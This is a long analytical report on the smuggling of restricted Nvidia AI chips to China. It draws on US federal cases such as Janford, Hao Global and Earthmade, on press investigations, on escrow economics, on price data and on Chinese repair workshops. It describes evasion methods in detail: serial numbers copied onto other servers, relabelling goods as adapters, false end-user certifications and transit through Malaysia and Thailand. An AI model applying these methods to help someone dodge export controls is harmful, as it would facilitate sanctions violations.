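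Five people involved in the trade told The Information that they had so far evaded detection during recent Supermicro inspections. Some customers copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought from Supermicro and attached them to other servers. In some cases, smugglers also changed the serial number in the server's operating system. According to the passage Allen quoted, smugglers did this after receiving notice of an inspection. An inspector who relied on the serial numbers would count a missing server as present.

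OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China* attributes the account of copied numbers to a person close to Supermicro. This person was anonymous too, but had less reason than a smuggler to boast that the company's checks had failed. The account also fits the allegations in a later federal case. According to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026), the defendants allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers.

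In December 2025 The Information reported a sequence much like William's, but with newer chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), unnamed sources said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips first installed in data centres in other countries. Companies developing server equipment reportedly inspected the installations, and smugglers then dismantled them and shipped the chips to China.

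## Front companies in the United States and money wired from abroad

William's buyer of record was a shell company in Malaysia. In other cases it was an American company. If a supplier in North Carolina sells a server to a company in Texas, the supplier ordinarily needs no export licence because the server has not left the country. The Texan company becomes the exporter and is responsible for the licence. However, this arrangement puts the smugglers' company, phones and bank account within reach of American investigators.

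Four of the cases below involve an American company of this kind. In the fifth, Americans ordered servers in the names of Thai companies. Some of the charges are still complaints. A complaint is a sworn accusation that starts a case, and a grand jury indictment normally has to follow it.

| Case | Goods | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s shipped; ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 loose H200s stopped | four people indicted; no plea or sentence known |
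| Hao Global, Texas | more than 7,000 H100s and H200s, shipped or attempted | owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025, no sentence known; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Earthmade Computer, California | servers worth more than $300 million | owner indicted in September 2026; no plea known |
| ALX Solutions, California | chips worth tens of millions of dollars | two people charged by complaint in August 2025; no plea or verdict known |
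| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | three people charged by complaint in March 2026; no later indictment or plea known |

The table may be missing one guilty plea. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counted two guilty pleas across four cases, including Janford, at the end of November. Those two could be Hao Global and its owner, but if the count covers only people, someone else has also pleaded guilty.

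### Janford Realtor

On 19 November 2025 federal agents arrested four people over a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned it. According to Gerut's Fortune article *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025), the indictment alleges that they and Jing Chen, who was in the country on a student visa, looked for customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second American company. The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, ran an electronics distributor in Alabama that allegedly supplied some of the chips.

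Prosecutors describe four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, through Malaysia, according to StratNews Global. Investigators stopped the third and fourth, which were to go through Thailand and together included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s.

The later orders had fewer chips but about the same computing power. By Epoch AI's conversion, the 400 A100s equal 126 H100s. If each supercomputer held eight GPUs, the two blocked exports would have totaled 130 H100-equivalents from about a third as many chips, most of them already built into working machines.

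The indictment alleges that the group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. Tom's Hardware treats this as the total value of the transactions, but the US Department of Justice says only that the money funded the scheme. At the usual price of about $10,000 each, 400 A100s would cost around $4 million, so the wired money would roughly cover the first two exports and none of the others. Ten H100-class servers would probably have cost another $3 million. Either some money arrived by another route or the customers had not yet paid in full.

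Nine of the 18 counts against Ho and seven of the 12 against Raymond are for money laundering. Li and Chen face four counts each. Tom's Hardware calls Raymond the leader of the operation, which fits poorly with Ho's larger number of counts and part-ownership of Janford.

Raymond's alleged role is the most awkward part of the case for anyone designing controls. Gerut reports that the indictment describes Raymond's company as licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and his LinkedIn profile presented it as a certified Nvidia partner. Distributors are supposed to question why an estate agent wants several hundred AI chips, but if the allegation is right, Raymond already knew the reason.

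The Justice Department says the four lied about where the chips were going. It does not say in its announcement who signed as end user or what first drew investigators to Janford.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The pleas became public on 8 December, when the US Department of Justice announced the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

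Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed the court papers, that is roughly what Hsu agreed to pay the computer maker Lenovo for more than 7,000 chips, or about $23,000 each. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* describes the same sum as Hao Global's sales to Chinese businesses. If Hsu charged a markup, the two descriptions cannot both be exactly right.

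The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards worth $10.8 million in total. A baseboard is the board that holds the GPUs in an eight-GPU server, without the rest of the computer. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

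The second order was five times as large. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The total price was $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

Fortune Global's only registered owner is a person named Wang Lei, but The Wire China connected the company to Shengda, a Shenzhen company that moves equipment for data centres. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Lenovo would have had no reason to look for these links, since Fortune Global was not its customer.

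BIS agents detained the first instalment of the second order in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. CyberScoop quotes court papers that describe "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". Covering Katy, a local news site, says the shipment contained 32 chips, but The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would hold 256 chips.

After losing the shipment, Hsu turned to a group of warehouses around New York. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn, workers at the warehouses covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The goods then left for Canada as "adapters", probably on their way to China. BIS investigators found five such shipments. Both the labels and the paperwork were false, so a customs officer comparing them would have had to recognise the hardware itself to detect the fraud.

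The operation ended after agents received a tip in early May 2025 about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent an undercover agent there two days later, then quietly removed the chips. The group apparently believed that thieves had taken them, and on 20 May somebody connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, on condition that a team could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised the inspectors. They opened the boxes on 27 May and were satisfied, and the $1 million arrived in a government-controlled bank account. The next day agents detained three lorries that came for the goods.

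Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 and faced a jury trial in Houston, so the relabelling and the recovery attempt remain allegations against them. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and up to five for the export violation, and had agreed to cooperate in return for a possible shorter sentence.

Lenovo called the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of taking part. Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the 2023 forecasts, asked in The Wire China whether Lenovo should have done more to check. The question is fair for the second order, in which a small Texas company with no obvious business in Thailand wanted 2,400 GPUs for a Thai user. Lenovo had less reason to be suspicious of the first order, because the stated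 user was American.

#### How the money travelled and how much hardware it bought

Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The money passed through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, which was consistent with the company's claim that it sold to customers in Southeast Asia.

At Lenovo's prices, $50 million would pay for about 2,200 chips, less than a third of the 7,000 Hsu had agreed to buy. The government also seized GPUs worth more than $50 million. Some of these may have belonged to another supplier, since two deliveries to the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts. Still, the number of Hsu's chips that reached China was probably far below 7,000.

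On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Elly Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department must prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time. Hsu's sales would have been illegal even under the later rule, because exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence.

### Earthmade Computer

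Hao Global was a shell company. Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, California, listed servers on its website and appeared to resell Nvidia products. An order from Earthmade for dozens of AI servers would therefore have looked less unusual than one from a business outside the computer trade, such as an estate agent.

Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment for conspiracy to break export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. In 2023 and 2024, Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted end users and destinations.

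Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to the indictment as reported in Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying other people's goods. A shipping company that pays for the goods is either trading on its own account or passing on a customer's money, and in both cases it is unlikely to run the servers itself.

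Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That is around $281,000 per server, a little below the $300,000 at which the Hong Kong dealer Mike valued his in the same year. If all the servers cost about the same, $300 million would have paid for more than 1,000 of them, compared with the 900 that William and Mike handled together.

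A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. The conversation suggests that Malaysian authorities were already asking where the servers were, though Kovar does not report what started the investigation.

The Justice Department did not name the servers' manufacturer. Kovar notes that Earthmade's website mostly offers Supermicro machines, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* says that the servers contained Nvidia components. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which goes further than the description of the charges. The indictment's "China-based buyer" could equally be a private company.

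### ALX Solutions and the Thai orders

The earlier case against ALX Solutions resembles the Earthmade case on a smaller scale. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran the company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested them in August 2025. Freifeld reported for Reuters at the time that the company was founded in 2022, shortly after the first export controls. They allegedly exported H100s and other technology to China from October 2022 until July 2025 without a licence.

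The complaint describes more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that did not appear to have paid for the goods. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. This is strong evidence that the chips were not meant for the stated destination, though it does not establish who used them. Agents who seized the defendants' phones found more direct evidence in messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia, according to PC Gamer. Geng handled the company's finances, so the payments would have been hard for him to overlook.

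The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English differs from the others because the supplier never delivered. In October 2023 English, who lives in Atlanta, ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million, saying he was acting for a company in Thailand. He signed a certification that the servers were not destined for China, according to The Washington Times (2026), and later transferred more than $20 million as part payment. The sale fell through when a further review could not verify the end user in Thailand.

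In April 2024 English tried again, ordering 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company. He signed a certification that this company was the end user, but that deal failed too.

English made the $20 million part payment, but probably not with his own money. The payment was 12 per cent of the price, far more than the deposit of under 3 per cent on Hsu's second order, but the supplier still carried out the check.

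An anonymous tip, as well as the supplier's doubts, helped expose the plan. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others about buying servers. The Daily Signal says that Nvidia and Supermicro alerted federal investigators. Both accounts could be true, since the companies could have made their own reports.

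Much of the prosecution's evidence comes from the defendants' messages. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch seeking partners to help move GPUs to China. Zheng told him to remove every reference to the country, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites the exchange from court records. CRN called the charges an indictment in its headline, but Gerut reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

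### Bank wires as evidence

A false end-user statement is easy to write, but the payment is harder to fake because somebody has to send the supplier the full price and the banks keep a record. When a Thai company is supposedly buying servers and a logistics company in Hong Kong pays the deposit, the end-user statement and the bank record cannot both be complete and accurate.

The timing of a payment can matter as much as its sender. Hsu received $1.5 million on 15 January and paid Lenovo the same amount on 17 January, so it would be hard to argue that he bought the baseboards as stock and found a Chinese customer later.

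Wire transfers also leave a lasting record. By the time Lui was arrested, the events in his indictment were about two years old and the servers were presumably in China, so no inspector could have found them at their declared address. But the record of $176 million in payments still existed.

Sending money into the United States to promote smuggling is itself money laundering under American law, even if the sender earned the money honestly. This probably explains why the Janford indictment contains so many money-laundering counts. Each carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a smuggling count.

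Wires are a poor measure of how much hardware moved, however. In the Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade cases, the wires that prosecutors describe fall short of the likely cost of all the goods:

- The Janford group received just over $3.89 million, which would barely cover the 400 A100s at ordinary prices and leave nothing for the later orders.
- Hao Global received over $50 million from China, against purchases of $160 million that were partly never completed.
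- Earthmade received $176 million from the two shipping companies, against exports of more than $300 million over a longer period.

Adding such figures together produces a total with no clear meaning. Faisal's total of $974 million appears to include Janford's wires, counted as the value of its chips, and shipments that agents stopped.

Wire transfers alone are not enough to identify the final customer. Hao Global's money passed through several countries before it reached Texas, and honest importers also pay through affiliates and agents. A foreign buyer can avoid an American bank account by using a company abroad, as William's client did, or can leave the money in escrow until delivery.

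In the cases where the starting point is known, investigators began with a tip or a suspicious order and turned to bank records later. Banks may still have reported suspicious transactions, but American banks must keep such reports secret, so they would not normally appear in a public complaint.

Payments from China are less suspicious when the American company is openly Chinese-owned, because a parent has ordinary reasons to fund its subsidiary. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such deals alone are not evidence of smuggling.

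Under the rule of 19 November 2026, falsely naming a Thai end user generally no longer lets a shipment leave the country without a licence. The seller would still not have to apply for one if told, as in Hsu's first false story, that the chips were staying in the United States.

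## Escrow and complete servers: the Blackwell trade of 2025

The bank wires in the American cases help show how smugglers paid their suppliers, but reveal less about how customers in China paid the smugglers, often weeks before any hardware arrived.

On 2 March 2025, a few months after Nvidia's Blackwell chips began reaching customers, The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that James Luo, a vendor in Shenzhen, had taken an order for more than a dozen Blackwell servers from a client in Shanghai. The client had placed about $3 million in escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's money until agreed conditions, such as delivery, are met. The published accounts do not identify who held the money or the conditions for releasing it to Luo.

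The $3 million was probably a deposit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries* gives a starting price of $600,000 for an eight-GPU Blackwell server from Chinese resellers. At that price, 13 servers would cost $7.8 million, and the money in escrow would cover about 38 per cent. It can hardly have been the full price, because $231,000 per server is less than the $240,000 to $320,000 that eight Blackwell chips alone cost through official channels.

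Delivery took six weeks or less on average, although Nvidia had said its newest chips were sold out until October. Luo's client was therefore committing money to hardware that was probably still in another country.

### Why buyers and sellers use escrow

A buyer whose goods never arrive can ordinarily sue. A Chinese company that sued a supplier in Malaysia would have to describe the deal in court, and the supplier might turn out to be a shell company with no assets. A supplier has even less reason to sue a customer who will not pay, since a lawsuit would put its own breach of US export rules on the public record.

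The law is less of an obstacle when both parties are in China, as Luo and his client were. Wu and Olcott's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025), a Financial Times investigation, cites lawyers who say that selling restricted chips is legal there if the import tariffs have been paid. A dealer who declares servers to customs as other goods, as the Hong Kong businessman Mike said he did, may not meet that condition.

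A Chinese court may side with a customer whose foreign partner backs out, citing US law. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes a Shanghai Maritime Court judgment over a cargo of surveillance equipment made by Hikvision, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. A Singaporean shipping line had returned the cargo to Shanghai, citing export controls. The court ordered the defendants to pay the cargo's full value plus interest, and held that complying with US controls was not a defence under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

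That precedent would help a chip buyer only a little. The shipping line had an affiliate in Shanghai, but a shell company set up for a single order has nothing in China for a court to seize. The law also targets foreign measures against particular Chinese companies, so a judge might not extend it to a licence rule that covers the whole country.

The parties therefore rely mostly on payment terms for protection. A seller may disappear after being paid in full in advance, while a buyer who is due to pay on delivery may back out after the seller has brought the servers across two borders.

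Prices fell fast enough in 2025 to make the second risk serious. Wu and Olcott report that a server with eight B200s cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May and 3 to 3.5 million by late July. A buyer who had ordered ten at the May price could save at least 5 million yuan ($700,000) by abandoning the order and buying elsewhere. The first seller would be left with stock that was losing value every week.

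Sellers also receive enquiries they do not believe, and a customer who has already put money in escrow is easier to take seriously. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) describes two requests, each to lease 128 eight-GPU servers. One provider said no single supplier in the market could deliver that many as a cluster, and industry insiders doubted that the buyers needed them.

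*Escrow*, in its simplest form, has four steps, which *Escrows are optics* (2021), a computer-science paper on blockchain payments, sets out:

1. The buyer deposits the price.
2. The seller checks that the money is there.
3. The seller ships the goods.
4. The buyer confirms receipt, and the money goes to the seller.

A seller who never ships gets no money. In the paper's version, the money in escrow can go only to the seller, so a buyer who has received the goods gains nothing by refusing to confirm receipt.

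A seller with enough bargaining power can avoid all this by demanding payment upfront. Nvidia reportedly did so for its licensed H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*. Customers had to pay in full when they ordered and could not cancel, even if their own government blocked the import. In a few cases they could offer commercial insurance or assets as security instead of cash. They bore the risk of a Chinese import ban but had little reason to doubt that Nvidia would deliver, while Luo's client could not be as sure that Luo would.

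### Who loses when customs seize a shipment

Suppose a dealer buys ten B200 servers abroad for $320,000 each and agrees to sell them in China for $480,000 each. The dealer spends $3.2 million and expects $4.8 million, a profit of $1.6 million before freight and other costs. Customs officers seize all ten servers on the way.

| Payment terms | Buyer | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment in advance, no refund | loses $4.8 million | gains $1.6 million |
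| 30 per cent deposit, no refund | loses $1.44 million | loses $1.76 million |
| Payment on delivery | loses nothing | loses $3.2 million |
| Full price in escrow, released on delivery | loses nothing | loses $3.2 million |
| Full price in escrow, released on dispatch | loses $4.8 million | gains $1.6 million |

In every row the two parties together lose $3.2 million, the cost of the servers. The payment terms only divide the loss between them.

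If the money is released on delivery, escrow protects the dealer against a seizure no better than payment on delivery would, but it stops the buyer from backing out if the market price falls before the servers arrive. If the money is released on dispatch, escrow protects the buyer against a dealer who never ships, but the buyer carries the whole risk of the journey. The release condition in Luo's deal is unknown, so nobody can tell whether he or his client would have borne the loss from a seizure.

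A strict version of the scheme in *Escrows are optics* would make the outcome worse, because the buyer would have no reason to release $4.8 million for servers that never came and no way to get it back. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019), a survey of weaknesses in such systems, recommends a time limit to stop money from getting stuck and notes that an early version of the online marketplace OpenBazaar had none.

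If payment is released on delivery, the dealer in this example breaks even when customs seize one shipment in three, because the profit on two successful orders covers the loss of the third. If the dealer can keep a 30 per cent deposit, the break-even rate rises to nearly one in two. Freight, bribes and the threat of prison would lower both figures, but an occasional seizure alone would not make the business unprofitable.

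The risk of a deposit also depends on who holds it. CRN reports that in the Zheng, Kelly and English case, the American supplier refunded the partial payment when it put the order on hold. A smuggler whose stock is in a customs warehouse may be unable to refund a buyer, even if willing.

### Dishonest agents, faulty goods and missing warranties

With escrow, the buyer must trust the agent instead of the seller, and the agent controls millions of dollars for a few weeks. The best-documented failures of this arrangement come from the online drug markets of the 2010s. Agora, one of the largest, held the buyer's payment until the buyer marked the order as complete, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017). Its competitor Evolution closed suddenly in March 2015 and kept the money it held in escrow. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), another study of these markets,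 describes a high turnover of platforms, some shut by the authorities and others by their own operators.

Unlike drug dealers, chip vendors in China trade openly, so they could use a law firm or an established payment company for escrow, which would suffer if it cheated a client. But an agent with a good reputation may not want the business, particularly if it has American customers or a dollar bank account. A seller can also invent an escrow company and hold the buyer's money himself.

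Technical safeguards help only partly. Money in OpenBazaar's escrow could move only if two of three parties approved: the buyer, the seller and a mediator. The mediator could not steal the funds alone but could still side unfairly with either party.

Some vendors on Agora avoided escrow by insisting that customers release the money before the goods arrived. A chip vendor with scarce stock could do the same, and customers with no other supplier would have to accept.

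Disputes over quality are harder for an agent to settle than disputes over delivery. Ordinary escrow can undo a sale by returning the goods to the seller and the money to the buyer. *A Regulatory System for Optimal Legal Transaction Throughput in Cryptocurrency Blockchains* (2021) points out that this was impossible on Silk Road, the first big drug market, because sellers gave no return address. A vendor in Shenzhen could take back a faulty server, but an overseas supplier that had sold it under a false end-user statement would probably refuse. If one of eight GPUs fails a week after delivery, the agent also has to decide whether it was already defective when sold, damaged in transit or misused by the buyer.

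Inspecting the chips before payment resolves some of the uncertainty, but in the Hao Global case the inspectors allegedly found the right chips and their group still lost $1 million to an undercover agent.

Escrow protects buyers least against hardware that fails months later, after the agent has paid the vendor. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. The parties could copy this by leaving part of the price in escrow for three years, but a vendor who needs cash for the next shipment would probably not agree. Some vendors gave their own guarantees instead, which protect the buyer only if the vendor is able and willing to honor them.

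### The Financial Times investigation

By the summer of 2025 buyers had less need for escrow, because many of the servers were already in China. Wu and Olcott describe deals that usually took place on the spot. Customers checked that the goods were genuine and took them away, and some vendors let them test a server first. The seller had already taken the risk of getting the server across the border, and the buyer could see that it worked before paying.

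An investigation published on 24 July 2025 estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20. The sellers were in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces. Their most popular chip was the B200, but they also sold H100s and H200s.

The usual product was a "rack" of eight B200s with the other parts and software needed to plug it into a data centre. It weighed close to 150 kg with packaging, so it was a single server, not a full cabinet. Supermicro lists an air-cooled server of this type with a shipping package 1.28 metres long. Servers of this size travel as ordinary freight, although Nvidia had two months earlier dismissed claims about the smuggling of "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" as "tall tales", as quoted by PC Gamer.

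One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with no shortage of stock. A data-centre operator said the controls produced only inefficiency and large profits for middlemen. Both had an interest in the business, although the operator presumably had to pay the prices it was complaining about.

#### What the contracts support

Wu and Olcott reviewed dozens of sales contracts and company filings, and spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Documents they saw show that several distributors began selling B200s in May to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. The contracts are much better evidence than shop listings because they record prices and quantities that the parties agreed to.

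The $1 billion total is less certain. It combines the contracts with information from people in the trade, and a signed contract does not prove that the servers arrived. Some distributors also sold to other distributors, so the same server could appear in two contracts. The article does not explain how the estimate allows for this double counting. If every sale had been of B200 servers at the article's prices, $1 billion would have bought 1,800 to 2,400 servers.

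Advertisements are even weaker evidence, because nobody verified that the advertised sales took place. Distributors posted photographs of boxes with the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus. Some sellers were already offering B300s, which were not due to enter mass production until the last quarter of the year. Wu and Olcott found no suggestion that the three server makers knew about the sales, and all three said they followed US export rules.

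Independent data-centre operators bought the servers and rented out the computing power. Other buyers included smaller firms in technology, finance and health care, and companies on the US trade blacklist. Most buyers were not among China's best-known technology companies. Those well-known companies that had operations abroad could not lawfully order the chips, install them in their own data centres or get Nvidia's support. A large Chinese company could still use smuggled chips by renting computing power, although the article does not identify any that did.

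#### Gate of the Era

One seller that stood out in the documents was a company in Anhui whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". It was founded in February 2025, when the industry was speculating that Washington would stop H20 sales. From mid-May it obtained at least two shipments of a few hundred B200 servers each, according to people with knowledge of the deals. Wu and Olcott put the sales of the company and its affiliates at close to $400 million.

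The shipment and sales figures are fairly consistent. At 3 to 4 million yuan a server, $400 million would buy roughly 700 to 950 servers, which two large shipments or three smaller ones could supply. The shipment figures come from people in the trade and the sales total is an estimate, so this consistency doesn't prove that either is correct.

Gate of the Era had not yet moved into its registered office, which was in a government-run industrial park for cryptography companies. A real estate investment group had occupied its previous registered address for more than two years and said it had no connection with the company. Gate of the Era declined to comment when reporters reached it by telephone. A buyer who had paid such a company in advance would have struggled to find anyone to complain to, which may help explain why customers preferred to test the servers and take them away immediately.

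Company filings list China Century, an AI firm in Shanghai, as the largest shareholder. China Century's website mentioned a laboratory in Silicon Valley and a supply-chain centre in Singapore, and named the cloud businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu as partners. China Century denied buying Nvidia chips or doing any business involving them, and said it did "smart city work". ByteDance's cloud business denied any involvement with the logo on the website, which China Century removed after the reporters asked about it. The ownership record is a lead for investigators, but it does not prove that China Century took part in the sales.

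### Server prices in 2025

Prices for Blackwell servers fell through the first half of the year as more of them reached China.

| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | eight-GPU Blackwell server | from $600,000 | resellers' asking price |
| Mid-May | eight-B200 server | more than 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | market price in the Financial Times |
| May and June | 308 AI servers bought by a Sharetronic subsidiary | average of 2.05 million yuan (about $299,000) | tax invoices |
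| Late July | eight-B200 server | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($419,000 to $489,000) | market price in the Financial Times |
| Late July | eight-H20 server, legal to export with a licence | more than 1 million yuan ($139,400) | industry sources' forecast |
| Late July | GB200 rack with 72 GPUs | close to 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) | one distributor's claim |

The often-quoted price of $489,000 was the top of the range in July, and a buyer might have paid $70,000 less. Traders gave Reuters a similar figure of more than 3 million yuan at about the same time (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025).

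Particle.news' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips* identifies the Supermicro machines on the Sharetronic invoices as H100 or H200 servers. If that is correct, a B200 server cost about one and a half times as much as one of these older servers. Supermicro and Dell said they had no record of selling to Sharetronic, and Sharetronic said it had bought through legal channels.

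Wu and Olcott put the July price at about 50 per cent above the American average for similar products. That implies an American price of $280,000 to $326,000 for a whole server, barely more than the $240,000 to $320,000 Tom's Hardware gives for the eight chips alone. Either the chips were cheaper than that in bulk or the real markup was below 50 per cent.

US policy also affected demand. Several distributors said sales of restricted chips dropped noticeably after the H20 became available again in July, because customers who could make do with a weaker chip now had a legal one at about a third of the price. Prices have since risen far above their 2025 level, and B300 servers were on offer for up to $3.4 million in November 2026 (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026).

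#### The claim about GB200 racks

The last price in the table is based on a distributor's claim to the Financial Times that it had sold ten GB200 racks. The newspaper could not verify the sale. Several other distributors advertised the same product at consistent prices and said it was available for collection in China, but they could have been copying one another or advertising the same few machines.

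A price of $5.6 million per rack is plausible, judging by a known sale elsewhere. The server maker Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million, or about $3.1 million each, according to PC Gamer. The markup would therefore be roughly 80 per cent. This is higher than for an eight-GPU server, which makes sense because a rack is much harder to move and install.

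Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* explains that the chips in the Indonesian racks stayed in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented them remotely. The racks are therefore not themselves evidence of smuggling, although PC Gamer describes the chips as having made their way to China.

Buyers in China had practical reasons to prefer the smaller B200 servers to the Grace Blackwell series. Industry insiders told Wu and Olcott that the B200 servers were easier to maintain. The Decoder gives the same explanation for the servers that DeepSeek reportedly obtained through smugglers, and adds that they were easier to transport.

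### Running the servers without Nvidia's support

Nvidia told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company services and supports only authorised products. In May 2026, a spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" as systems became larger and more complex.

By July 2025, however, Chinese companies had built a business repairing this hardware. Two Shenzhen repair firms described in BNN Bloomberg's article said about a dozen small companies offered the service. They mostly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other chips. Repair is legal in China, though both Shenzhen firms asked to remain anonymous.

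The first firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners created a separate company, which said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. Its advertising showed a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff could reproduce a customer's data centre and check that a repair had worked. The second firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and said it could handle 200 a month.

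Repair work includes testing software, replacing fans and broken parts, and finding faults in circuit boards and memory. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation based on visits to dealers and workshops in China, found repairers who salvaged components from dead boards of banned GPUs and modified cards by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's versions. Salvage lets these workshops get parts without relying on Nvidia, as long as enough broken boards are available.

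The fees are low compared with the price of the hardware. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Repairing all eight GPUs in a server once at the highest rate would cost 160,000 yuan, or 8 per cent of the average price on the Sharetronic invoices. The second firm charged about a tenth of a GPU's original price. Industry sources said a GPU usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair.

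Downtime probably costs more than repairs. According to SMM, a supplier in Inner Mongolia offered H100 servers for 80,000 yuan in July 2026, presumably the monthly rent for each server. At that rate, a month of downtime would cost a server's owner four times the highest repair fee. Customers with a warranty can get a replacement GPU, while the owner of a smuggled server has to wait for a workshop to repair it or keep spares.

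At the same rent of 80,000 yuan a month, a server that cost 2.05 million yuan would earn back its price in about 26 months, before electricity, staff and repairs, which suggests that the business can still make money. The prospective customer in Inner Mongolia thought that rent was too high, so the real period may be longer. Even so, data-centre operators kept buying at a markup and customers kept renting from them, which is hard to reconcile with "a losing proposition".

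Nvidia's argument is more convincing for the newest and largest systems. The repair firms' experience in 2025 was mostly with H100s and A100s, and their monthly figures are self-reported. Supermicro's *AI Training SuperServer SYS-421GE-NBRT-LCC*, a product sheet for a liquid-cooled server with eight B200s, states that customers must buy it as part of a complete rack with onsite service. A smuggler could still move such a rack, but the buyer would need engineers able to install the cooling and find leaks without the manufacturer's help. Wu and Olcott note that the Chinese projects using restricted chips were much smaller than the data centres large technology companies were building elsewhere.

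## The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

In the summer of 2025, distributors in China advertised B200 servers with photographs of Super Micro boxes. A federal case in Manhattan may explain where some of those servers came from. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, declared itself the end user, and sent most of them to China. The people accused of lying to Super Micro include one of its founders, whereas in the Hao Global case a customer lied to Lenovo.

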